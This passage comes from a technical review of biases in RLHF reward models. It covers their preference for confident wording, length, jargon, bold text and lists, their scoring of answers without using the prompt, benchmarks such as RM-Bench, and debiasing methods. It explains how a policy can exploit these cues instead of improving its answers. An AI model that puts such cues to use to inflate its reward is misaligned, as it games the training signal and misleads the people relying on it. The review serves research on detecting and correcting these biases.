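Suppose someone asks for the capital of Australia. One answer is "The capital is Sydney", and the other is "I'm not entirely sure, but I think it's Canberra". Assume that direct answers from this source are right 80% of the time (odds of 4 to 1), that hedged ones are right 60% of the time (1.5 to 1), and that exactly one of these two is right. If the tone is independent of what the judge already knows, Bayes' rule gives

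$$\text{odds of Canberra after seeing the tone} = \text{odds of Canberra before} \times \frac{1.5}{4}$$

A judge who knows nothing about Australia starts with odds of 1 for Canberra and ends with 0.375, a 73% probability for Sydney. A judge who is 95% sure of Canberra starts with odds of 19 and ends with about 7, an 88% probability for Canberra. The tone should change the verdict only if the judge was initially less than 73% sure of Canberra.

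This could partly justify the reward models' preferences in the second column of Fein and colleagues' table, where the two answers differ and the tone might help to pick the right one. It doesn't justify those in the first column, where both versions give the same wrong answer, so there is no right one for the tone to help pick. A reward model that identifies the answer as wrong should score the hedged version higher.

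The factor of 1.5/4 also depends on how the source writes. If training teaches a policy to drop hedges from right and wrong answers alike, direct wording no longer predicts correctness and the factor should be 1. A reward model trained on older answers will still apply the old factor. Tone can therefore be reasonable evidence for judging a fixed set of answers, but relying on it can be harmful when the score is used to train the writer.

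### Pairs that differ in one property

Technical vocabulary and neat lists can also make an answer look expert. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested five such properties in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness (many broad claims instead of a few specific ones).

For each property, the researchers had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate it. In one example, a plain sentence about exercise, blood pressure and body weight became one about "hemodynamic homeostasis" and "adipocyte lipolysis". Rewriting can also change other things, such as grammar or polish, so the model then rewrote the exaggerated answer without the property, and the researchers compared the two rewritten versions instead of using the original.

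Each property had 100 questions. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Bharadwaj and colleagues compared these verdicts with those of four reward models, all trained on the same public collection of preference pairs from Skywork, and three general language models acting as judges.

The reward models favoured the exaggerated version in more than 60% of cases. They preferred the structured answer 89.5% of the time and the wordier one 60.1% of the time. They disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs overall, and on more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness, which is worse than chance.

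By contrast, both the reward models and people strongly preferred lists, and they disagreed on only about 13% of pairs. The reward models also chose sycophantic answers about as often as people, who chose them about 50% of the time. The general language models chose them 75% to 85% of the time.

A reward model can agree with people about sycophancy and still be inaccurate. Fein and colleagues added a user's wrong suggestion to questions that their reward models could otherwise answer correctly. The models then favored the suggestion in 24% (Skywork-Qwen-8B) to 63% (DeBERTa) of cases.

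### Is the fault in the data or in the learning?

Bharadwaj and colleagues measured how strongly each property predicted choices within the rewritten pairs. Averaged over the five properties, the correlation was −0.12 for people, who slightly disliked the exaggerated versions, and +0.36 for a strong reward model, which clearly favored them.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 of the reward models' training pairs. When only one of the two answers used a list, it was the preferred one 65.5% of the time. For jargon the figure was 54.4%. The data therefore favored both properties, but jargon only weakly. They conclude that reward models can amplify small imbalances in the data.

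The comparison overstates the amplification, because a reward model gives the same response the same score every time, while people's choices vary. Even a bonus for jargon that fits the 54.4% exactly would decide every pair in which nothing else differs, just as a tiny bonus per token would.

This doesn't explain the change of sign, since a correctly learned small dislike would have made the reward model reject the exaggerated versions. For jargon, the sign probably changed because the training data and the test measured different things. People liked jargon less in the rewritten pairs, where little else differed, than in the training pairs. In ordinary answers, technical terms often come with real expertise, and the judges may have been rewarding the expertise. The recorded preferences don't show which of the two they rewarded, and the standard training objective doesn't require a reward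 model to separate them.

The preference for vague answers is harder to attribute to the training data. People's choices had about the same correlation with vagueness in the training pairs as in the rewritten ones, yet the reward models favoured vague answers. They may have learned to reward something that accompanies vagueness, such as mentioning many aspects of a question. The preference could also come from the language model each reward model was built on. Counting one property at a time can't distinguish these explanations.

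### Bold text and lists

An experiment that changes only the training data gives a clearer answer. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) first measured existing preferences for formatting. For each format, such as bold text, they collected 200 answers that used it and made a second version of each with only that format removed. The table shows how often five models preferred the formatted version, with ties counted as half.

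| Model | Bold | List | Emoji | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo as judge | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% | 87.3% |
| Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B | 99.3% | 88.8% | 97.3% | 75.0% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% | 27.0% |
| FsfairX-Llama-3-8B | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% | 64.5% |
| OffsetBias-Llama-3-8B | 77.5% | 84.0% | 28.0% | 62.0% |

Zhang and colleagues treat 50% as the unbiased result. That is debatable, because bold text can help a reader find the main point, and people seem to like it. In about 50,000 human comparisons, bold text appeared in 7.6% of preferred answers and 4.5% of the others. A fixed preference for bold is still a problem in training, since a policy can add bold text more easily than it can improve an answer.

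The last two rows show that correcting some biases can worsen another. OffsetBias is FsfairX trained further on data designed to remove several other biases. Its preference for bold text fell by 18 points, but its preference for lists rose by 15.5.

For the main experiment, Zhang and colleagues removed every pair containing bold text or lists from a preference dataset. A reward model trained on the remaining pairs preferred bold text 57.5% of the time and lists 51%. They then added pairs in which only the preferred answer had the format. Bold pairs making up 0.7% of the dataset raised the preference for bold text to 88%. The same share of list pairs raised the preference for lists to 77.5%. Even 0.14%, which is about 100 pairs at most, raised it to 71.5%.

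Such small amounts, less than 1% of the data, are probably enough because no other examples counteract them. The two answers in an added pair differ only in format, so the reward model can fit the pair only by scoring the winning answer's format higher. The rest of the dataset contains no bold text or lists, so training on it never penalises that preference. In a normal dataset, where many bold answers lose, the same number of pairs would presumably have less effect.

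So the data alone can create the bias. Policies trained with the altered reward models also used the favoured formats more often, even though the starting model already used them a lot.

### RM-Bench

Preferring a bold answer to an identical plain one does little harm by itself. The bias matters more when formatting outweighs correctness. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, introduced a benchmark for this. One of their examples has three answers about Schrödinger's cat:

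- The first correctly states that the cat illustrates quantum superposition. One reward model gave it 4.48.
- The second is the same except that it replaces "superposition" with "entanglement", which is wrong. It scored 4.47.
- The third repeats this error and adds a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics. It scored 4.66.

The error cost 0.01 points, and the empty clause earned 0.19.

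RM-Bench has 1,327 prompts on chat, safety, maths and code. Each has a correct or appropriate answer and a wrong or inappropriate one. In the chat, maths and code parts, GPT-4o wrote both, so a reward model can't succeed by recognising the stronger writer. Each answer comes in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold text. Pairing every style of the correct answer with every style of the wrong one gives nine comparisons, in three groups:

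- **Easy:** the correct answer has the more elaborate style.
- **Normal:** both have the same style.
- **Hard:** the wrong answer has the more elaborate style.

A reward model that judged only content would do about equally well on all three. One that judged only style would score 100% on Easy and 0% on Hard. The table compares the best model from the original 2024 tests with results from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which introduced reward models trained on 26 million filtered preference pairs.

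| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% |
| The same, with extra relabelled pairs | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% |

In 2024, the best model overall did worse than guessing on Hard, and its accuracy on Hard maths questions was only 28.4%. The strongest newer models have nearly closed the gap between Easy and Hard, though small ones still score more than 30 points lower on Hard. *Skill-RM* (2026) reports a three-group average of 92.8% for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B and 91.5% for its own method, which uses a 27-billion-parameter language model as the judge.

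A high Hard score alone doesn't prove that a model judges content, because a model could also score well by picking the plainer answer. *JudgeProfile* (2026) reports results for 21 language-model judges on a single Hard pairing, in which the correct answer is always the plainer one. Their average accuracy rose from 65% to 94% after they adapted to that pairing. Some of this gain may come from learning to pick the plainer answer.

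In a clearer example, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026, *Patterning in Practice*) reweighted a reward model's training pairs to reduce its style bias. Accuracy on Hard rose from 42.4% to 56.6%, but accuracy on Easy fell from 87.6% to 73.6%, and Normal stayed at about 70%. The model relied less on style but was no better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. The gap between Easy and Hard is therefore the better measure of style bias, and accuracy on Normal is the better measure of ability. The best Skywork models score well on all three groups, so a simple preference for plain answers can't explain their results.

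RM-Bench also always ranks the correct answer above the wrong one, but people don't always judge that way. In the chat part, concise answers average 40 tokens and the formatted wrong ones 489. A reader might reasonably prefer a detailed answer with one error to a single correct sentence. This objection is weaker for maths and code, where Liu and colleagues checked final answers or ran tests on the programs.

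A reward model can do well on RM-Bench and still favor confident wording. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scored 86.5% on Hard, but in tests by Fein and colleagues, who call it Skywork-Llama-8B, it preferred the direct wrong answer to the hedged one about 95% of the time. RM-Bench couldn't have revealed this because it varies length and Markdown but not tone. Newer evaluations cover more properties. *BiasReducer* (2026), for example, uses both a benchmark with separate tests for assertiveness, appeals to authority and emotional tone, and a set of comparisons in which people chose the shorter or plainer answer.

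## Reward models that score an answer without using the question

A reward model can reward length, confident wording and formatting without using the question, because all three are properties of the answer. The equivalent of the hypothesis-only test for a reward model is to delete the question, or swap it for another, and measure how much of the model's ranking of answers stays the same.

### Deleting and swapping the question

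In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) had a language model write several solutions to each maths problem and a reward model for maths pick one. They repeated the selection with the question deleted, and again with the question replaced by one from a different problem. The table gives the share of problems solved correctly, averaged over four benchmarks, when the reward model picked from eight solutions.

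| Solver and reward model | No selection | Full question | Question deleted | Question swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Skywork 1.5B | 64.4% | 66.2% | 66.0% | 65.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Skywork 7B | 64.4% | 66.7% | 65.8% | 64.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Llama 8B (scores whole solutions) | 24.8% | 35.2% | 32.2% | 24.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Llama 8B (scores each step) | 24.8% | 33.0% | 31.1% | 23.2% |

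For the weaker solver, Llama-3.2-1B, selection raised accuracy by 8 to 10 points, and roughly three quarters of that gain remained when the reward model scored answers without the question. The Qwen results are less informative because selection gained only about two points even with the question.

Swapping the question for a different one hurt selection more than deleting it. In three of the four rows, selection with the wrong question was no better than no selection. These reward models therefore do respond to the question, at least when it conflicts with the solution. Replacing only the numbers in the question changed the scores most, especially on GSM8K. Xu and colleagues conclude that the models mainly check whether a solution is consistent with itself and with any question present, rather than whether it solves the problem.

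The deletion result alone doesn't prove that there is a shortcut. A maths solution usually repeats the numbers in the question, and a teacher can often find an arithmetic slip without seeing the problem. The eight solutions were also all attempts at the right problem, so the choice between them seldom depended on which problem it was. The study didn't measure how well people can rank the same solutions without the question, so it is unclear how much of the ranking should stay the same when the question is deleted.

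### Splitting the reward in two

The score for prompt $x$ and answer $y$ can be written as

$$r(x, y) = a(y) + b(x, y)$$

Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, call $a$ the prompt-free reward and $b$ the prompt-related reward. The prompt-free reward does not depend on the question.

Suppose a reward model has learned only $a(y)$, and gives 2 to a well-written sentence and 0 to a clumsy one. The two questions below come from a benchmark in *The Trickle-down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023). One asks for the primary colours in subtractive colour models, which describe inks, and the other asks for those in additive models, which describe light. The answers and scores are invented.

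| Pair | Question | Better answer | Worse answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test pair 1 | Subtractive | "They are cyan, magenta and yellow." (2) | "blue and some others" (0) |
| Test pair 2 | Additive | "They are red, green and blue." (2) | "yellow maybe" (0) |
| New pair | Subtractive | "cyan magenta yellow" (0) | "They are red, green and blue." (2) |

The model gets both test pairs right, but in the new pair it gives the fluent answer to the wrong question an 88% chance of being preferred.

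Ordinary test sets contain few pairs like the third one, because both answers usually come from people or models that had seen the question. In best-of-N, too, every candidate is an attempt at the right question. Reinforcement learning is riskier because, if the reward is $a(y)$ alone, only the KL penalty still favours answers that fit the question. If $\beta$ is small, the policy can shift towards answers with a high $a(y)$, whatever the question.

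The split isn't unique, since one can add any function of $y$ to $a$ and subtract it from $b$. Mao and colleagues settle this by looking at the score gap between two answers, $\Delta r(x) = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$. They choose the prompt-free gap $\Delta a$ so that

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\sigma(\Delta r(x) - \Delta a)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where the average is over prompts that could have produced the two answers. What remains, the prompt-related gap, then favours neither answer on average. For example, if $y_1$ leads by 3 on one prompt and trails by 1 on another, and both prompts have equal weight, the prompt-free gap is 1 and the prompt-related gaps are +2 and −2.

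They average preference probabilities because a few extreme scores can dominate an average of rewards. In their example, the first answer scores a million on 0.1% of prompts and 0 on the rest, while the second scores 0 on those prompts and 1 on the rest. The first answer's average reward is 1,000 and the second's is 0.999, but the second wins on 99.9% of prompts.

Most datasets have only one prompt for each pair of answers, so Mao and colleagues borrow other prompts from the dataset and choose how much weight to give the original. The measured size of the prompt-free part depends on that weight.

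### What other swap tests found

Mao and colleagues took an existing reward model, QRM-Llama3-8B, and replaced the prompts in two of its training datasets with random ones. The gaps between the model's scores for preferred and rejected answers stayed centred on roughly the same values. A model could reasonably prefer the better-written answer even when neither fits the prompt, but the gaps should shrink if they came largely from how well the answers addressed the question.

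The benchmark by Shen and colleagues is harder, because the swapped questions are similar. Reward models built on LLaMA-7B scored the right answer above the answer to the other question in 53.6% of cases, compared with 82.8% for people and 50% for guessing. In the reverse test, which fixes the answer and compares the two questions, the models were right 49.4% of the time and people 81.7%. The human figures come from only 100 examples, which the researchers judged themselves, but the gap is large.

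The reverse test is less informative than the first. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, point out that Bradley-Terry training doesn't constrain a term $c(x)$ that depends only on the prompt, because the term adds the same amount to both answers' scores. A reward model could therefore rank the answers to each question correctly and still compare answers to different questions incorrectly. For the same reason, a score can change a lot after a swap without the ranking changing.

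The prompt-only term can still contain useful information. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used reward models to select the best 30% of answers from a pool covering many prompts. Subtracting each prompt's average score, estimated from separate answers, didn't change any ranking within a prompt, but it lowered the average human rating of the selected answers by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a 0-to-4 scale for all six main reward models.

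*RMGAP* (2026) reverses the swap by having a language model write a new prompt for each of several answers, describing a situation in which that answer fits best. A reward model that used only $a(y)$ would score exactly 50% on pairs of these answers, barring ties, because it would rate the same answer higher under both prompts.

Reward models for robots can fail swap tests too. These models estimate from video how much of an instructed task the robot has completed. *ProgressCompass* (2026) paired videos with instructions from an unrelated domain, so the correct estimate was always zero. Three existing models were off by an average of 25 to 49 points out of 100. A fourth had no error, but its estimate had also ended at −63.8 with the correct instruction. A model can therefore pass a swap test just by giving low scores, so the test needs a comparison with the right prompt.

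### Training on answers from different prompts

Other kinds of pairs might force a reward model to use the prompt if ordinary pairs don't. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM* (short for "robust reward model"), extended the idea behind Singhal and colleagues' random pairing. For each prompt, they took its own two answers and four answers from two other randomly chosen prompts. These six answers form 15 pairs, including the original pair. Eight pairs match one of the prompt's own answers with an answer from another prompt, and the prompt's own answer is labeled the winner. The other six pairs contain only answers from other prompts and are labeled ties.

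Over the whole dataset, each answer wins four of the pairs with a winner under its own prompt and loses four under other prompts. The winners and losers are therefore the same answers, with the same average length, amount of bold text and share of hedges, so no property of the answer alone can predict the winner better than chance across these pairs. This removes even cues that nobody has thought of, an advantage over balancing the data for length. The ties discourage any remaining bonus for one irrelevant answer over another.

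A reward model trained on the original and added pairs together can still favor longer answers, although Liu and colleagues argue that this training completely removes the influence of cues like length. The original pairs are still in the data, and the longer answer is preferred in about 60% of them. A reward model that gives every irrelevant answer 0 points, and every relevant answer 10 points plus a small bonus for length, fits all 14 added pairs and still scores the longer of two relevant answers higher.

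The method reduced the bias considerably. Liu and colleagues started with 700,000 preference pairs. They ran an ordinary reward model on a random half of the mixed pairs and added those on which its prediction was clearly off, which brought the total to 2.4 million examples. Both reward models in the table started from Gemma-2-9b-it. The policies in the last two rows were trained with DPO, each on answers ranked by one of the reward models.

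| Measure | Ordinary reward model | RRM |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench: chat | 97.8% | 96.5% |
| RewardBench: hard chat | 51.5% | 65.6% |
| RewardBench: safety | 78.5% | 83.9% |
| RewardBench: reasoning | 94.6% | 90.6% |
| Policy's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | 33.5% | 52.5% |
| Policy's average answer length, in characters | 2,416 | 1,723 |

Liu and colleagues suggest that maths and code are less affected by these cues, which would explain why reasoning didn't improve but not why it got worse. The model can judge most of the added pairs by topic alone, so it may have learned little about correctness from them. Leaving out the ties changed the adjusted win rate by less than a point.

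They also planted a cue by adding "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of a tenth of the preferred answers in the training data. In best-of-N, the ordinary reward model then selected answers with this opening more often than RRM did. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) also reports that adding random answers from other prompts is effective.

Mao and colleagues' method selects from the existing pairs instead of adding new ones. At each training step, it uses pairs with a small or negative prompt-free gap and puts the others back for later. In a dataset where the longer answer won 80% of pairs, this meant more training on pairs where the shorter answer won. A small reward model's accuracy on RewardBench rose from 50.6% to 55.8%. With a larger model, Llama-3-8B, and a standard dataset, accuracy was 72% with ordinary training, 77% with RRM and 82% with the new method.

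In another experiment, they added copies of existing pairs with the preference reversed and an instruction to answer as briefly or as fully as possible, so that the reversed preference made sense. Ordinary training on this mixture gave an accuracy of 46.4% on RewardBench, compared with 52.0% without the copies, while the new method gave 51.6%. But the new method recovered the accuracy by favouring the original pairs over the copies, so the result doesn't show that the reward model learned to follow the length instruction.

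*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measures an answer's relevance to the prompt directly. A small decoder predicts a numerical representation of the prompt from the answer, much as Belinkov and colleagues' objective for NLI involved predicting the premise. A larger error suggests that the answer fits the prompt less well. When a language model rewrote preferred answers in a different style, the error was lower for the original than for the rewrite in up to 87.7% of cases. The error was no better than chance at telling preferred answers from rejected ones, so it measures something other than overall quality.

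Using this error in reward model training raised accuracy on RewardBench from 83.2% to 86.8%. But a safe refusal may contain less information about a dangerous request than an answer that complies with it, so the refusal looks off-topic. Lu and colleagues therefore switch the term off when the preferred answer's error is much larger than the rejected one's.

### How far the comparison with NLI goes

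SNLI's workers wrote each hypothesis to fit a given label, but in most preference data the answers are written first and labelled afterwards. The cues that predict the label therefore come from the raters' tastes and the habits of the models that wrote the answers. If one model wrote most of the preferred answers, the phrases it uses often predict the label even if no rater noticed them. Fein and colleagues found that reward models systematically favour or penalise answers that resemble the style of particular language models. RLCD is closer to SNLI because some of its answers are deliberately generated to be worse.

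The comparison with NLI fails in one important respect, because some answers are better than others for almost any question. An NLI label describes a relation between two sentences, so the hypothesis alone determines it only when the hypothesis is true or false whatever the premise. But an answer that contradicts itself, breaks off in the middle or contains a false sum is usually worse than one that doesn't, whatever the question. A reward model should have learned such differences, and they belong in $a(y)$. Reducing this prompt-free part to zero would therefore remove some information about real quality along with the shortcuts.

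The prompt-related part can also contain shortcuts. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists overlap among the biases it corrects, measured as the share of the answer's tokens that also occur in the question. This cue is the counterpart of lexical overlap in NLI, and it belongs in $b(x,y)$ because computing it requires both texts. RRM's added pairs might encourage a reward model to rely on overlap, since an answer usually shares more words with its own prompt than with a random one. A reward model that counted shared words could also pass a test with unrelated questions. It would do worse on Shen and colleagues' pairs, because the two questions share most of their words.

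## Correcting reward models and rankings for length and style

Some of the score that can be predicted from an answer without seeing the question reflects real quality, so developers can't simply remove all of it. Most corrections target a particular cue, such as length, and try to remove its effect on the score. Developers can do this in the training pairs, in the training objective, in the finished model, or in the comparison that turns scores and votes into a ranking.

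### Rewriting the training pairs

In ordinary preference pairs, the longer answer usually has different content too, so the judge's choice doesn't show whether length or content mattered. A language model can write pairs that differ only in length or only in content. The developer has to decide in advance which property to vary, and the language model has to vary it without changing anything else.

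Kim, Oh and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, used rewritten answers to detect and correct length bias. They started with 50,000 pairs in which the longer answer was preferred. GPT-4o-mini wrote new versions of the answers, some with the same content at a different length and others with worse content at the same length. If a reward model scores the longer answer above the shorter one, but reverses that ranking when the longer answer is cut to the same length, then length probably decided the first comparison. Kim and colleagues flagged a pair when more than half of such rewrites reversed the ranking, which happened for 47% of pairs. For the flagged pairs, they trained the reward model to score the shorter answer above the shortened version of the longer one, and each original answer above its degraded version.

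A policy trained with the corrected reward model wrote answers 45% shorter than one trained with the original. Its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval was 37.2%, compared with 19.0% for the policy trained with the original.

The reward model's own results are less impressive. Its accuracy rose from 24.9% to 49.3% on pairs from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models, in which people had preferred a clearly shorter answer. On RewardBench it rose from 48.6% to 50.6%. Guessing would score about 50% on both, so a model that had stopped using length and learned nothing else would do equally well. It is therefore unclear why the policy improved. Brevity alone doesn't explain it, because a policy trained against another length-corrected reward model wrote answers about as short and had a win rate of only 12.2%.

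The new labels may also be wrong, because they come from the reward model's changed ranking and no person compared the shortened A with B. Kim and colleagues used a classifier to check that the rewrites kept the meaning, but shortening A may still have removed something that the original judge liked.

Bharadwaj and colleagues used simpler pairs to correct the reward model's bias on the five properties they had tested. For each property, such as jargon, they took training pairs in which neither answer had it and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer. They then trained the reward model to prefer the originally chosen answer to the altered one, and mixed in ordinary Chatbot Arena pairs to limit how far the training data shifted. The model's average disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%.

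That average combines three improvements and two setbacks. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. Before the correction, the reward models' preference for lists was about as strong as people's, and their preference for sycophancy was slightly weaker. The setbacks probably occurred because the answer with the added property always loses in these pairs, which teaches the model to penalize the property rather than ignore it. Training the model to ignore the property would also require pairs in which the winning answer has it.

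### Separating length from quality during training

Another approach keeps the pairs and changes the training objective. It requires measuring the cue in every training answer, which is easy for length but harder for a cue such as flattery.

*ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) puts two output layers, or heads, on the same network and trains the sum of their scores to predict the preferences. Training also pushes the first head's score to correlate with length and the second's not to. Reinforcement learning then uses only the second head.

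ODIN measures dependence on length with the Pearson correlation, which captures only the linear part of a relationship. If answers of 50, 100 and 150 tokens score 0, 1 and 0, the score depends entirely on length, but its correlation with length is zero.

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, deal with this by fitting a curve. Their method, FiMi-RM, starts by training an ordinary reward model, with its length bias. Next, a small network that receives only an answer's length learns to produce an output $\hat r$ that tracks the reward model's score $r$ as closely as possible. In the final stage, the reward model trains on

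$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} + |\rho(r, \hat r)|$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}$ is the usual Bradley-Terry loss and $\rho$ is the Pearson correlation within a batch of examples. In the three-answer example, the small network would learn the peak at 100 tokens, and the penalty would be at its maximum. The two networks take turns training, eight steps at a time, so the curve keeps up as the reward model changes.

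The fitted curve rose almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens and then flattened, in some cases falling slightly. A fixed penalty per token can't match this shape, because a penalty large enough to correct the short answers overcorrects the long ones.

The table shows results for reward models built on Qwen2.5-7B. The last column gives the length-adjusted win rate of the answers each reward model selected in best-of-8, against answers from the model before preference training.

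| Reward model | Accuracy when the longer answer was preferred | Accuracy when the shorter one was | All pairs | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.7% | 56.9% | 70.1% | 68.3% |
| Fixed penalty per token | 79.8% | 59.0% | 70.5% | 69.2% |
| ODIN | 78.6% | 59.5% | 70.1% | 71.4% |
| FiMi-RM | 73.6% | 65.7% | 69.8% | 72.6% |

FiMi-RM lost seven points on the first group and gained nearly nine on the second. Zhao and colleagues argue that the loss doesn't mean the model judges worse, since a rule that always picks the longer answer would score 100% on that group. They also concede that people may have good reasons to prefer more detailed answers, in which case a correlation of zero is the wrong target.

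Mutual information is a more general measure of dependence, because it is zero only when two quantities are statistically independent. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, train a reward model to maximise

$$I(\text{preference};\, x, y, \bar y) \;-\; \lambda\, I(\text{preference};\, b)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ and $\bar y$ are the two answers, and $b$ is a label for the cue, for example whether $y$ is the longer answer. Ordinary preference training already raises a lower bound on the first term. For the second, a small classifier tries to predict $b$ from the difference between the network's internal representations of the two answers, and the reward model incurs a penalty to the extent that the classifier succeeds. This closely resembles the adversarial training that Belinkov and colleagues used against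 hypothesis-only cues. It works with any cue that someone can label.

One test used training data with planted pairs that favoured bold text and lists. An ordinary reward model chose the bold version of an answer 89.0% of the time and the list version 92.5%. With the penalty, these figures fell to 51.2% and 52.0%. Accuracy rose by 6.5 to 8.7 points on three of RewardBench's four parts and fell by 5.3 points on the fourth.

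Length bias was harder to remove. The correlation between score and length on RM-Bench fell only from 0.533 to 0.468, possibly because the label records which answer is longer but not by how much. Scores rose with length even though the preferred answers in the training data were shorter on average. Together with their prompts, the preferred answers averaged 623 tokens and the rejected ones 707.

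### Editing a finished reward model

Retraining takes time and data, and many developers use reward models that others trained. Fein and colleagues instead edit the numbers inside a finished model. To do this, they need pairs of texts that differ only in the cue, such as a concise and a padded solution to the same maths problem.

The reward model reads each text and produces a long list of numbers, $h$, just before its final layer. Averaging $h$ over the padded texts and over the concise ones, and subtracting, gives a direction associated with padding:

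$$p = \frac{\bar h^{+} - \bar h^{-}}{\lVert \bar h^{+} - \bar h^{-} \rVert}$$

For every new answer, the edit then removes the part of $h$ that lies along this direction:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h - \alpha\,(p^{\top} h)\,p$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ removes the whole component, which is called null-space projection. If the final layer is linear, $r = w^{\top}h + c$, the edit changes the score by $-\alpha\,(w^{\top}p)(p^{\top}h)$. When the model rewards padding, $w^{\top}p$ is positive and the edit lowers the scores of padded answers relative to concise ones. When the model penalises padding, as several newer ones do, $w^{\top}p$ is negative and the edit raises them, so the developer doesn't need to know the direction of the bias.

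For the older DeBERTa model, the rank correlation between score and length on RewardBench 2 fell from 0.61 to 0.07, even though the length direction came only from maths problems. For Skywork-Llama-8B, it rose from 0.27 to 0.31. Fein and colleagues expected this increase because the model had penalised padded maths solutions. Its scores already rose with length on RewardBench 2's more varied prompts, so the correction learned from maths slightly strengthened that tendency. For best-of-64 on chat prompts, the researchers built new directions from chat answers, and the average size of the correlation across the five models fell from 0.10 to 0.04. The length edit lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%.

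The edit for hedging worked especially well. After it, every model preferred direct wording on questions whose answers it had ranked correctly and hedged wording on the others.

The strength of the edit matters. For labels of low, medium and high confidence, full removal raised the correlation between Skywork-Qwen-8B's favoured label and its correctness from 0.18 to 0.39, but the correlation vanished at $\alpha = 1.5$. Skywork-Llama-8B started with a higher correlation of 0.35, which full removal lowered to 0.13.

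Fein and colleagues couldn't use the method to reduce sycophantic agreement with users' wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing some other problem. This can happen when $p$ overlaps with the direction that represents quality. Suppose the score is the component of $h$ along this quality direction, and the cosine of the angle between the direction and $p$ is $c$. Removing $p$ leaves a fraction $1 - c^2$ of any difference in quality. If $c$ is 0.2, 96% of the difference remains, but if $c$ is 0.9, only 19% does.

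They put sensitivity to the writing style of particular language models in the same class of bias. They measured how typical an answer was of one language model compared with several others, and correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, but each reward model had some of 0.2 to 0.4. Because style is mixed up with content and its effect varies by prompt, they don't expect a single direction to capture it.

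*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* describes a method that edits individual neurons. It needs a formula for each cue, in this case length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text and word overlap with the question. The method correlates every neuron's activation with every cue across 500 examples and selects the neurons with the strongest positive and negative correlations. When the model scores a new answer, the method fixes these neurons at their median values, so they no longer vary between answers. The selected neurons made up less than 2% of the total, and most were in the network's early layers.

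### How much correction is too much

Researchers can use RM-Bench to check whether a correction has gone too far. A reward model that ignored style would score about the same on the benchmark's Easy, Normal and Hard pairs. If a corrected model scores higher on Hard pairs than on Easy ones, it has started to prefer plain answers, because the correct answer in a Hard pair is the plainer one.

The next table shows the results of this test for two reward models. Local regression, the method from *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), estimates the usual reward for answers of similar length and subtracts it. The fixed penalty subtracts 0.001 from the reward for each character.

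| Reward model | Correction | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Gemma2-2B | None | 86.7% | 71.5% | 45.7% |
| | Fixed length penalty | 84.0% | 71.6% | 51.3% |
| | Local regression | 69.5% | 70.2% | 67.0% |
| | Neuron editing | 86.2% | 71.9% | 47.6% |
| FsfairX-Llama-3-8B | None | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% |
| | Fixed length penalty | 82.4% | 77.1% | 59.6% |
| | Local regression | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% |
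| | Neuron editing | 89.0% | 75.7% | 49.0% |

Local regression made GRM almost neutral between elaborate and plain answers, but it changed FsfairX's strong preference for elaborate answers into a preference for plain ones. The average of the three columns was 71.3% both before and after, so a single overall score would not have shown the reversal.

Much of the accuracy on Easy came from style, so an effective correction has to lower it unless the model also gets better at judging content. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, however, treats any loss on Easy as a drawback and presents neuron editing as a way to avoid it. Neuron editing avoided overcorrection here mainly by correcting very little, leaving gaps of about 39 and 40 points between Easy and Hard.

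Overcorrection recurs because the right amount of correction depends on the reward model, the kind of text and how much people value the length or style being corrected for. Local regression, for example, subtracts the average reward for each length. This removes any undeserved bonus for long answers, but also any reward they earn on average by being better.

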